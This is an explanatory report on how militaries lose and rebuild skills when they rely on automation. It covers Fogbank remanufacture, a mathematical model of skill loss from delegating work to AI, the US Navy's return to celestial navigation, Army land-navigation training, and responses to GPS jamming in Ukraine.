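NNSA recognised the risk and made a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material in case Fogbank failed. It fell short on all three:

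- The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.
- Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because NNSA moved the money to other weapons. When work resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product.
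- NNSA shelved the alternative material in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme called this kind of assumption "often wrong".

In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million, but only $22 million went toward fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million paid for the alternative material, and $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

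TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a Los Alamos article about the effort to remake Fogbank. A new team reconstructed the process from historical records and made a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed the old impurity, so the team had to change the process to put it back. Following the surviving records had not been enough to reproduce the material. NNSA certified the revised process in 2008, about eight years after deciding to restart production.

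In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. It described its difficulties as normal for any complex new production line but admitted that retirements had made them worse. The impurity counts against this denial, because a team that fully understood the old process would presumably have kept the impurity in from the start.

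But NNSA's point about the new production line was reasonable. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. In another post, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's findings as evidence of poor planning and incompetent management. Better managers might have relearned the process on schedule, so the $69 million and the lost year can't all be attributed with confidence to the loss of skill.

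The Navy managed in the meantime by replacing ageing parts in its existing warheads, and it started fitting the refurbished ones in April 2009, a year later than planned. An army relearning to plot targets by hand would not need a new factory or a safety review of one, so restoring a simple manual skill would probably take less time than the Fogbank case suggests. The case is most relevant as evidence that records can omit a detail that turns out to matter.

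### A model in which skill loss feeds on itself

*The enrichment paradox*, a paper by three electrical engineers at a South Korean university, mathematically models the loss of skill in a population that can hand tasks to AI. Its title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators. In the model, better AI can destabilise human skill in a similar way.

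The model has two variables, each running from 0 to 1. *H* is human capability, and *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand over. A third quantity, *K*, is the capability of the AI and stays fixed. Two equations describe how capability and delegation change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the capability equation, people learn at a rate α and forget at a rate β. They learn faster when they do more of the tasks themselves (1 − D), and more slowly when they know very little (H + ε) or approach mastery (1 − H). The small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows for learning from almost nothing. Forgetting increases with delegation. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone with a capability of 0.8 begins to lose skill once they delegate more than about a quarter of their tasks.

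In the delegation equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are (K − H), and γ sets how strongly they respond to that gap. They also hand over more when average delegation in the population (D̄) is higher, and δ sets the strength of this social pressure.

Together the equations produce a feedback loop. People who delegate lose practice and become less capable, which widens the gap between them and the AI, so they delegate more. If the AI is less capable than a fully skilled person (K below 1), the population can settle into full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, depending on where it starts, and both states are stable.

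### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

In the equations, the skilled state becomes unstable only at K = 1, when the AI matches a fully skilled person. The paper's better-known threshold of about 0.85 comes from computer simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation added. When K was below 0.80, average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90, and 0.045 when K was 0.95. A small improvement in the AI could therefore cause a large loss of skill. Changing the model's settings moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

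The paper attributes the difference between 0.85 and 1 to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence early. But the starting point matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work. If K is above 0.7, their delegation and capability both grow at first, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. The supplementary material describes people who start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent of their work. According to the equations, they keep nearly all their skill for every K below 1. In this model, a force that adopts AI while its crews are highly trained would therefore be much safer than the figure of 0.85 suggests.

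The meaning of K for a military task is also unclear. The paper estimates it by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025. None of these tests measures gunnery or navigation. The simulations also include a setting for the range of tasks the AI covers, which appears in neither equation. The paper uses this range to argue that calculators are harmless, despite being excellent, because they replace only arithmetic. Losing one narrow skill may matter little to a society's overall abilities, but a commander may need that skill.

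### Is the loss irreversible?

The paper's equations do not support its claim that a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. The supplementary material estimates that people starting from zero would need about 2,000 time units to reach half of full capability after giving up AI completely, but solving the equation gives about 92. Even if people kept learning at their very slow starting rate, they would need only 1,000 units, and in the equation they learn faster as soon as they know something. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which fits a start from 1 per cent capability.

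With the model's baseline values, people who delegate everything take about 154 time units to fall from full capability to 1 per cent. If they then stop delegating, they climb back to 90 per cent in about 121 units, so recovery in this model is no slower than loss.

The stronger trap in the model arises because people choose to delegate. As long as a better AI is available, people with little skill have good reason to keep using it, so they never get the practice they need. A military can break this loop more easily than a society can, because a commander can order crews to work by hand, but the commander would have to accept poor performance while they learned.

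Outside help also speeds recovery. In the paper, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. The paper recommends protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which would help keep ε from falling too low. The equations track only average capability, so they treat a force in which everyone is at 10 per cent the same as one in which a tenth of the members are experts, even though the second has people who can teach the rest.

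AI failures also help preserve skills, because each one forces people to practise. In simulations with K at 0.9, average capability ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it failed a quarter of the time. The paper's proposal for compulsory practice without AI relies on the same mechanism.

### What data support the model?

The researchers used four civilian studies to estimate how fast people forget:

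| Group | Decline used in the model | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions |
| Doctors doing colonoscopies | 21% | 12 weeks |
| Users of satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months |
| Airline pilots | 38% | about 240 months |

None of these can test the model, because each supplies one decline and the researchers chose one forgetting rate to match it. Such a fit always succeeds and, as the researchers acknowledge, leaves no data for a test. Some of the declines are also rough conversions. The navigation figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, and the pilot figure treats 38 per cent of pilots failing a task as a 38 per cent fall in capability. The students scored 17 per cent below a comparison group, so they may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they had.

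A larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. *The enrichment paradox* fitted the capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation. Two simpler types of curve fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters, so the equation scored better than both after a standard statistical penalty for complexity.

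This is evidence that scores and internet use moved together roughly as the equation describes. But school reforms or other changes could also have moved the scores, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot establish the cause. The average for developed countries fell from 500 to 472, which on the model's scale is a drop in capability from about 0.64 to 0.60, far smaller than the collapse the model predicts. The test also left out the delegation equation, so it did not check the feedback loop.

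The researchers call the threshold a hypothesis. They say long-running studies still need to test the predictions that capability drops suddenly as AI improves and that people do not simply recover when the AI is gone. They used no military data in the model.

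## What happened when the US Navy dropped celestial navigation and brought it back?

Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. Midshipmen at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis learned it for more than a century. Then the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS) made the skill seem unnecessary, and the Navy cut the training in stages, ending it in 2006. It began to bring the training back in 2011 and was still expanding it in 2026.

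### How a star becomes a position

At any moment, each star is directly above one point on the Earth's surface. A navigator who knows the exact time can look up that point for the sun, moon, planets and 57 stars in the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables. The navigator then measures the star's angle above the horizon with a sextant, a hand-held instrument with mirrors and a sliding arm. If the star is straight overhead, the ship is at that point. If it is 50 degrees above the horizon, the ship is 40 degrees from the point, or 2,400 nautical miles, since each degree on the Earth's surface covers 60.

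The ship could therefore be anywhere on a huge circle around the point. But the navigator knows roughly where he is, so he needs only the nearest piece of the circle, which he draws on his chart as a straight line. A second star gives him a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. If he has only the sun, he must wait for it to move across the sky before he can draw a line that crosses the first.

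An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the measured angle moves the line of position by a nautical mile, and a clock that is four seconds wrong can move the position by about as much because the Earth is turning. The navigator has to measure the angle from a moving deck, and he can measure stars only for short periods around dawn and dusk, when both the stars and the horizon are visible. The calculation is another source of error. In the 1990s, midshipmen sometimes had to enter 20 figures for each star, according to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*.

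A Navy computer program called STELLA now does the calculation instantly, but a person still has to take the sextant reading. In Fairbanks's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* (2020), Lieutenant Ben Pedersen, the navigator of the mine countermeasures ship, said that his navigation school had supplied the readings and students had only typed them in. He found the work harder at sea, where the solutions were not always perfect.

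Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who taught at the Academy, told the Associated Press that a skilled navigator could get within 1.5 miles of the true position. Another instructor, Lieutenant Alex Reardon, thought even a skilled navigator might be off by several miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within yards, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. An error of a mile or two rarely matters in the middle of an ocean, but near a coast it could put a ship aground. Patriot's crew sailed 1,100 miles by the sun and stars in July 2020, but went back to their usual instruments in the crowded waters near their home port in Japan.

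### Why do the dates conflict?

Accounts differ on whether the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 1998, 2000 or 2006, mainly because they refer to different groups of sailors.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Navy drops the skill from ship inspections and from exams for quartermasters, its enlisted navigation specialists |
| 1998 | Naval Academy cuts its full course but keeps some lessons |
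| 2000 | Officer-training programmes at civilian universities stop teaching it |
| 2006 | Naval Academy ends its remaining lessons, and the Navy ends training in the fleet |
| 2011 | Training returns for officers who serve as ship navigators |
| 2015 | Lessons return for midshipmen |
| 2019 | First quartermasters graduate from a course with 40 added hours of it |

The 1998 date caused the most confusion. The Academy had announced that it would replace pencil-and-paper calculation with commercial software and keep teaching the sextant, according to Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars*. But newspapers reported that it was abandoning celestial navigation, and The New York Times published an editorial regretting the loss. The Academy did drop the required second-year course, and the remaining lessons ended within a few years.

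The length of the gap therefore varied by group. Future ship navigators went about five years without training, midshipmen about nine, and students in the university programmes about fifteen. The Coast Guard Academy had a shorter gap. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it once taught coastal and celestial navigation in semester-long courses, then condensed them into one, and taught no celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008. The academy later resumed teaching it to first-year and final-year cadets.

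The Navy stopped testing celestial navigation before it stopped teaching it. In Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*, Master Chief James Fox, a quartermaster on the amphibious ship, said the inspections and exam questions ended in the mid-1990s. Ocean Navigator reported that shortly before the 1998 cut, a review board recommended that the Naval Academy drop the subject because it was "seldom used in the fleet". Ships may have used it less partly because the Navy had stopped checking. Fox, who joined the Navy in 1990, was eventually the only quartermaster on his ship who had learned it in an ordinary classroom.

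The other reason for the cuts was limited training time, since young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, the Navy's complex electronic chart. "We don't have infinite training time available," Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*.

### Why did the Navy want it back?

Navy officials gave different reasons for the return. The Associated Press attributed it to the growing threat of cyber attacks, and Rogers complained that GPS had left the Navy with no backup. But Lieutenant Commander Kate Meadows, a Navy spokeswoman, told reporters that fear of cyber attacks had played no part in the Academy's decision. The Academy's own announcement, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), described electrical faults, failing satellites and worn-out systems as more likely causes of a breakdown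 than hackers. Others worried about jamming, in which an enemy drowns out the satellite signal with radio noise.

These threats call for different fallbacks. Jamming can cut off GPS while the ship's computers keep working, so a navigator can take a sight with his sextant and use STELLA for the arithmetic. If the ship loses power, he may lose STELLA too and have to calculate by hand. Reardon had been on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded. Some systems had batteries, but these would not last forever, and he found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable with celestial navigation.

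White also wanted officers to understand the basics well enough to question an electronic chart, which can be wrong without looking wrong. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, some systems switch to dead reckoning when they lose the GPS signal. They estimate the ship's position from its last known position, course and speed, and the ship's symbol keeps moving across the display. A star sight accurate to two miles could reveal that the ship had drifted ten miles.

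Celestial navigation would not catch every error. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran aground on a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed in the wrong place. A perfect star sight would have given the crew the same latitude and longitude as GPS, and they would have plotted it on the same faulty chart. To catch the error, they needed to pay attention to the lighthouses, and a Navy investigation found that they had failed to do so.

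Lessons in electronic navigation had pushed celestial navigation out of the timetable. By 2016, electronic systems had become easier to use, so officers needed less time to learn them, which left some room for celestial navigation.

### Three hours in a classroom

The Academy began in 2015 by adding three hours on celestial navigation to Navigation 310, an existing course for third-year midshipmen. Students saw slides, did homework and took tests based on a standard textbook. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that they learned the theory but not how to use a sextant.

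The Academy called this "celestial familiarization", an accurate name for training that stopped short of proficiency. A midshipman who is familiar with the method can explain why two lines cross at the ship's position, but proficiency means being able to produce those lines from a moving deck, at dusk, to the accuracy the ship needs. Peter Hogan, a midshipman who first held a sextant in 2016, thought he could spend a whole year of class just learning to use it in the field.

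Hogan's guess may be too high, but professional courses take far longer than three hours. Around the same time, the Navy's school for surface officers in Newport, Rhode Island, gave its students 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. MITAGS, a maritime training centre, runs a 19-day course called *Celestial Navigation (Operational Level)*, which American merchant sailors can take if they want certain officer licences. It extended the course from two weeks to three after feedback from students.

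Outside the classroom, the Academy's offshore sailing team got more practice by navigating by the stars in a race to Bermuda, using GPS only for the first 50 miles. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year also got some exposure to celestial navigation on summer training cruises, though Arneson's account doesn't give their accuracy.

Enlisted sailors waited longest for celestial navigation training to return. The Navy planned to have a new course for quartermasters ready in 2016. The U.S. Navy's *First Class Graduates from Updated SWOSU QM A School* (2019) reports that the first 19 graduates of an updated eight-week course, which added 40 hours of celestial navigation, finished in June 2019. By then the Navy was improving navigation training more widely, after two fatal collisions in 2017.

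### The Surface Navigation Course

The officers and senior quartermasters who will run a ship's navigation take the Surface Navigation Course in Newport, also called the Surface Navigator Course. The U.S. Navy's *SWOS Graduates First Enlisted Surface Navigator; Awards New 0202 NEC* (2015) reported that in February 2015 the Navy lengthened the course from four weeks to five and opened it to enlisted sailors. The course was still five weeks long in 2025 but had grown to seven by the summer of 2026.

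Students now take sextant readings of the noon sun from the school's roof and visit a planetarium to learn the stars. They also learn radar, paper charts and the Voyage Management System, so only part of the extra two weeks can have gone to celestial navigation. In the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, course supervisor Walter O'Donnell said he starts with the manual methods so that graduates can notice when an electronic chart "doesn't look right".

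The Navy has also raised its expectations of quartermasters. The current *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Quartermaster (QM)* has a section on celestial navigation for each of the three career levels, while the April 2025 edition had none for the most senior level.

Sailors were using sextants at sea in 2026, including on operations. A photograph in the U.S. Department of War's *Taking Sight* (2026) shows a sailor on the destroyer USS Delbert D. Black calculating the ship's position in the Middle East on 16 April. Peña's photograph in *Routine Operations aboard USS Gonzalez (DDG 66)* (2026) shows a quartermaster measuring the sun's height in the Mediterranean on 23 May. The photographs are evidence that sailors used celestial navigation, but they do not show how accurate the results were.

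### Can the fleet do it?

The Navy does not appear to have published any measure of how well its crews navigate by the stars. It has reported a 17 per cent rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students since the Newport course grew longer. But that figure covers the whole course, not just celestial navigation, and it does not measure whether students keep using a sextant after they pass.

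Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a "day's work in navigation" by the sun and stars each day. The nearest thing to a measure is one instructor's informal count, reported in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025). O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had done a day's work, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first part of the job they gave up when paperwork piled up. The count measures practice rather than skill, but these students were preparing to run navigation on their ships, so other officers may well have practised even less.

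Patriot's captain had likewise said in 2020 that sailors learned the method briefly and rarely practised it at sea. By 2026 the commander of the surface fleet had ordered all ships to practise it on open-ocean voyages. The daily rule had not made this a habit, so the success of the new order may depend on how firmly captains enforce it.

Prepared crews on several ships have shown that they can navigate without electronic aids. In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego in five days. Its bridge team worked out every position by hand, without GPS, electronic charts or STELLA. The ship was five nautical miles off its planned track on the first day, stayed within two for the rest of the voyage, and was within one when it reached San Diego.

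The crew also had to get used to waiting. They normally went 12 hours overnight without a position fix, and clouds twice extended the wait beyond 15 hours. A ship that steers one degree off course for 12 hours at 16 knots ends up more than three nautical miles off its intended track, so a small mistake in the evening could grow until dawn before anyone found it.

Essex was far better prepared than an ordinary ship that suddenly loses GPS. Its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Caroline Stanton, had been training the crew since she came aboard in April 2021. On earlier legs of the deployment, they had practised plotting by the stars and checked their answers against GPS. O'Donnell joined the voyage, and he and Stanton each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. Sailors in the combat centre watched the GPS position throughout and had orders to step in if Essex strayed ten miles, as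 the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* describes.

The destroyer USS Porter made a similar crossing of the Atlantic in June 2023, after its navigator and senior quartermaster expressed interest. These voyages show that a modern crew can navigate by the stars, but they are little evidence of how many crews have the skill, because crews with keen navigators are likely to do better than average. O'Donnell and his co-author think any graduate of the navigators' course could navigate by the stars with STELLA and paper charts, though they also say many graduates do not keep practising.

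### Who still knew how?

The Navy still had plenty of expertise to draw on. The US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. When the Naval Academy rebuilt its lessons in 2015, Captain Timothy Tisch, a Kings Point instructor, shared his materials.

Kings Point students also helped at sea. In 2016 Commander Justin Harts, captain of the destroyer USS Benfold, was due to take four of them on patrol. He admitted he was "pretty rusty" and not up to teaching celestial navigation himself, so he asked the students to work with his quartermasters to navigate the ship from Japan to Guam without GPS. Their first position, from Mars and several stars, was within five nautical miles of the GPS reading. According to Harts in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, the ship was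 never more than four miles off its track over the 1,341-mile trip.

Civilian licensing probably helped preserve the expertise. Merchant sailors need approved training in celestial navigation for certain licences, which gives schools a steady supply of students and a reason to keep instructors. Cadets at the Cal Poly Maritime Academy in California still practise with sextants on its training ship. The Coast Guard also continues to train future officers on the Eagle, a sailing ship with dozens of sextants.

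Expertise that depended on volunteers was less durable. In the early 1980s a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded the Navigation Foundation to keep in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country had to turn GPS off in an emergency and train many navigators at once. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002, four years before the Navy ended its training. Carraway said it disbanded because "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

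The Navy also kept much of what it needed to teach the skill again. When the Academy cut the course, museums and yachtsmen asked for its sextants, but it kept them. The tables and textbooks stayed in print. Unlike the scientists who had to remake Fogbank, a navigator could look up every step of the calculation and learn the physical part from someone who still did it professionally.

### A fallback alongside GPS

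The Navy restored celestial navigation as a fallback, but ships still normally find their position by GPS, so the Navy did not reverse automation. Even O'Donnell and his co-author ask only that ships make one voyage without electronics each time they cross the Atlantic or Pacific, not that the sextant become the everyday instrument again.

Nobody withdrew GPS, so the case does not show whether a commander could give it up if necessary. A crew as good as Essex's could still cross an ocean without it. But when the lessons returned, Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer, pointed out that the armed forces also use GPS to synchronise their operations. Star sights cannot replace it for that purpose, so a ship might reach a battle without GPS but still need it to fight alongside others.

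The case gives better evidence about how long rebuilding takes. Fifteen years passed between the return of navigator training in 2011 and the seven-week course of 2026, but the Navy was in no hurry. Stanton got a crew ready in about ten months while the ship did its other duties. A faster effort would need a capable navigator on every ship at once, so the number of people like Stanton would probably limit it.

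Stanton's crew learned celestial navigation while GPS still worked, so they could check each position they calculated from the stars against GPS and see how far off they were. If an enemy had already destroyed the satellites, they would have had to learn without that check. It is therefore much easier to restore celestial navigation before losing GPS than afterwards.

Celestial navigation is also an unusually easy skill to recover. Its steps are written down, and a civilian profession kept teaching it while the Navy did not. An army that forgot how to aim its guns by hand would have no civilian instructors to borrow.

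## What happens when a dependent force loses GPS or another system in war?

Soldiers who lose GPS in a battle may need their position within minutes, whereas a ship in mid-ocean can usually wait until dusk to fix its position by the stars. Some other GPS functions cannot be performed manually. Much of the evidence on what armies do when a system they rely on stops working comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam satellite signals.

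### What GPS does besides showing position

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so an enemy can easily jam them. An enemy can also spoof a receiver by broadcasting false signals that make it report the wrong place.

The satellites also supply an extremely precise clock. Radios, weapons and drones use the time, the position or both.

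| Use | What GPS supplies | What people can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving on foot or by vehicle | Position | Use a map and compass, more slowly |
| Tracking friendly units | Each unit's position, which its equipment reports automatically | Report positions by radio and mark them on a map, with delays |
| Synchronising radios and networks | A common, precise time | Set some radio clocks by hand, but not to the accuracy that the most demanding uses need |
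| Guiding shells, rockets and bombs | Position during flight | Nothing after launch, though a crew can fire unguided weapons instead |
| Flying drones | Position for holding still, following a route and returning home | Steer by the drone's camera, as long as the link to the pilot lasts |

Timing has the weakest fallback. Several receivers can locate an enemy radar by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even that small a disagreement between clocks can put the estimate off by hundreds of metres. Nobody can set a clock that accurately by hand. An atomic clock can keep good time for a while without satellites, but the force still depends on a machine.

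Without guided shells, an artillery battery has to attack differently, firing many shells at an area where it might have fired one at a building. Even a force that had kept all its manual skills would therefore lose a great deal of capability if it lost GPS.

### Do people who rely on GPS navigate worse without it?

Most of the evidence comes from civilians. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had everyone find objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. Some people solve these mazes by learning where things lie in relation to each other, and others by memorising turns. They told the methods apart by rearranging the paths and asking people how they had found the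 objects.

Drivers with more GPS experience relied less on the layout, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps, but these links were weak. The correlations ranged from about −0.20 to −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in those scores.

Thirteen of the drivers came back three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on a test with rearranged paths, with a correlation of −0.68. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. Hours of GPS use also had a statistically significant link with only three of the eleven measures.

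Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline. Heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than other people rated theirs, which suggests that they were not using GPS to make up for a weakness. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability in the same study. They had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people with high ratings learned faster but did worse once the paths changed. Someone with a poor memory for places might therefore rely on GPS without realising that their memory is poor.

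Later research has not settled whether GPS use causes poorer navigation. Delfi's *Uuring*, an Estonian news report, describes a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which frequent GPS users had slightly worse knowledge of their surroundings and a slightly poorer sense of direction. Most of the studies tested people only once. The researchers thought the effect could run both ways, since people who find navigation hard may use GPS more and then practise even less. *How is GPS used?* (2024) summarises other studies, which found that people who depended on GPS were more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore.

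*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older drivers who used GPS more rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have developed their abilities before GPS became common. If so, sergeants who learned to navigate with maps may navigate better without GPS than recruits who have always had it, and never learning the skill would be a bigger problem than losing it through disuse.

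A study funded by the US Department of Defense may provide some evidence, though its subjects are undergraduates, not troops. According to Military Times' *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (2026), Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball of the University of Texas at Arlington planned to start on 1 August 2026 and deliver their findings by the summer of 2027. Volunteers explore a small virtual city with various navigation aids, then the researchers remove the aids and test what the volunteers remember. The $200,000 study should show which designs leave people least able to cope when an aid fails, but it will not measure how years of reliance affect soldiers.

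### The US Army's return to maps and compasses

Results from the Army's own courses are more directly relevant. Land navigation means finding points on the ground with a map, compass and protractor. A soldier measures the direction to the next point on the map, follows it with the compass, counts paces to judge the distance, and checks hills and streams against the map. A one-degree error puts him about 17 metres off course after a kilometre.

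By the mid-2010s, some soldiers thought the skill had already been lost. Staff Sergeant Erick Avalos, a former drill sergeant leader, complained in Army Times' *Back to basics Army dials up traditional soldiering once again* (2016) that even senior sergeants were not familiar with it, and called it "completely lost in the Army". Around that time, the Army was routinely taking GPS away from brigades at its National Training Center as degraded-mode training, and introducing soldiers to maps from the basic course upwards, General David Perkins told Breaking Defense. Units first had to learn to recognise when they were being jammed.

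Even so, in 2018 the Army cut land navigation from the Basic Leader Course, which soldiers must take to become sergeants, to make room for more classroom teaching. According to *Return to Land Navigation Training* (Smith, 2024), the Army expected units to check such basic skills themselves, but units had trouble scheduling this.

In 2022 the Army tried land navigation again at three of the course's schools, where students had to find three points out of four to pass. Coffee or Die (2022) reported that a senior sergeant in the Army's training command put the failure rate at 40 to 60 per cent. A spokesman for the command replied that the sample was very small and that some students had not navigated with a map since basic training. The small sample is a good reason for caution, but the lack of practice is less reassuring, because a soldier who suddenly loses GPS in a war may not have practised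 since basic training either.

Some parts of the Army had kept the skill. *Have Soldiers Forgotten How to Use a Map and Compass?* (Beynon, 2022) reports that only about 6 per cent of students failed the navigation tests at Ranger School, an elite course. Ranger students are unusually motivated to prepare, so part of the gap comes from who takes the test. Still, the Army had plenty of expertise to draw on.

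Land navigation training returned more widely in 2024. *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* (Trujillo, 2024) reported that the first class to complete the restored course without GPS at Fort Bliss, Texas, had a 98 per cent success rate that August. An instructor there said that some students did not know how to plot points and others had forgotten, which suggests both never-skilling and atrophy among the students.

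The students walked the course in teams for safety, so the 98 per cent does not mean that nearly all of them could navigate. Suppose half could have done it alone, roughly as in the 2022 trial. A randomly chosen team of four would then have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one navigator (1 − 0.5⁴). That may be good enough in battle, where soldiers usually move in small teams, but a team with only one navigator has nobody to replace him if he is wounded.

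The class spent two days on the subject, including the practical test. Returning the subject to the course took about two years from the trial because the Army had to write a curriculum, inspect the sites, and train and certify the instructors. Soldiers could therefore relearn the basics far faster than the Army could arrange to teach them, and a force in a hurry would gain most by shortening the administrative work.

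Soldiers still train with map and compass. In June 2026, *Nobody Outranks an Eight-Digit Grid Coordinate* (Hoffert, 2026) described an Army support group in Montana using them to search the hills for points, starting at 1.30 in the morning. In October, leaders of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a US unit based in Germany, listed map reading among the "previous basics" and drones, defence against drones and hiding electronic signals among the new ones (Military Times, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*, 2026). In December, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reported renewed emphasis on basic skills for battlefields where soldiers might have neither GPS nor radio.

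In December 2024, soldiers from the same regiment also attended a class on MAPS, a vehicle navigation system that resists jamming and spoofing (McCarty, 2024, *2nd Cavalry Regiment builds expertise ahead of new nav tech roll out*). The U.S. Army's *Next-gen navigation systems reach Army units* reports that a later version warned another brigade of a threat during training with jammed GPS. MAPS should keep working where an ordinary receiver fails, but it also gives crews less reason to navigate by map.

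### What did armies do when jamming spoiled their weapons in Ukraine?

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS and normally lands within a few metres of its target. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. In May 2024 The Washington Post cited confidential Ukrainian assessments that the success rate had fallen below 10 per cent over several months. Ukraine had stopped using the shell in 2023. The accounts differ on how fast accuracy fell, but in both the shell became nearly useless as a precision weapon.

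GPS-guided weapons usually also carry an inertial guidance system, which measures acceleration and uses it to calculate how far the weapon has moved. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the error in position after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*², or 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Real systems have other errors and ways of correcting them, but the calculation shows why it is hard to hit a small target with inertial guidance alone. Even a skilled gun crew cannot correct this error, because it arises after the shell has left the barrel.

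Ukrainian gunners kept firing unguided shells, which had always made up most of their fire. Unguided fire takes more rounds per target and demands more of the crew. It still relies partly on software, since many Ukrainian crews calculate their aim with Kropyva, a mapping and fire-control program that runs on a tablet.

Other weapons received technical fixes. CNN reported in May 2023 that American officials had helped Ukraine adjust the software of its HIMARS rocket launchers and urged it to find and destroy Russian jammers. The Washington Post reported that GPS-guided bombs began to miss within weeks of reaching Ukraine that year, by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. A year later the US Air Force ordered seekers that let such bombs home in on the jammers.

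Drone units on both sides have replaced vulnerable radio links with fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone as it flies. The pilot still steers by hand, so the cable preserves a manual skill. Ukraine's last-mile autonomy modules instead finish the attack after the pilot has lost contact.

Russia is working on ways to guide drones and missiles without satellites. Its reconnaissance drones photograph Ukrainian territory so that a weapon's computer can compare its camera view with stored images, according to UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian aviation expert, told UNN that such modules start at several thousand dollars and usually cost no more than $10,000 to $20,000. The Romanian news report *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*, from Adevărul, adds that Ukrainian intelligence found an optical system on modernised Geran-4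 drones, along with a magnetometer that corrects drift in the inertial unit. Bad weather, poor light or a changed landscape can make camera guidance unreliable, so it may need its own backup.

| Problem | Response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Guided shells missed | Ordinary unguided shells | Older method with more work for the crew |
| Guided rockets missed | Revised software | Machine |
| Guided rockets missed | Attacks on the jammers | Removal of the cause |
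| Guided bombs missed | Seekers that home in on jammers | Machine |
| Pilots lost contact with drones | Fibre-optic cable | Machine, with a human pilot |
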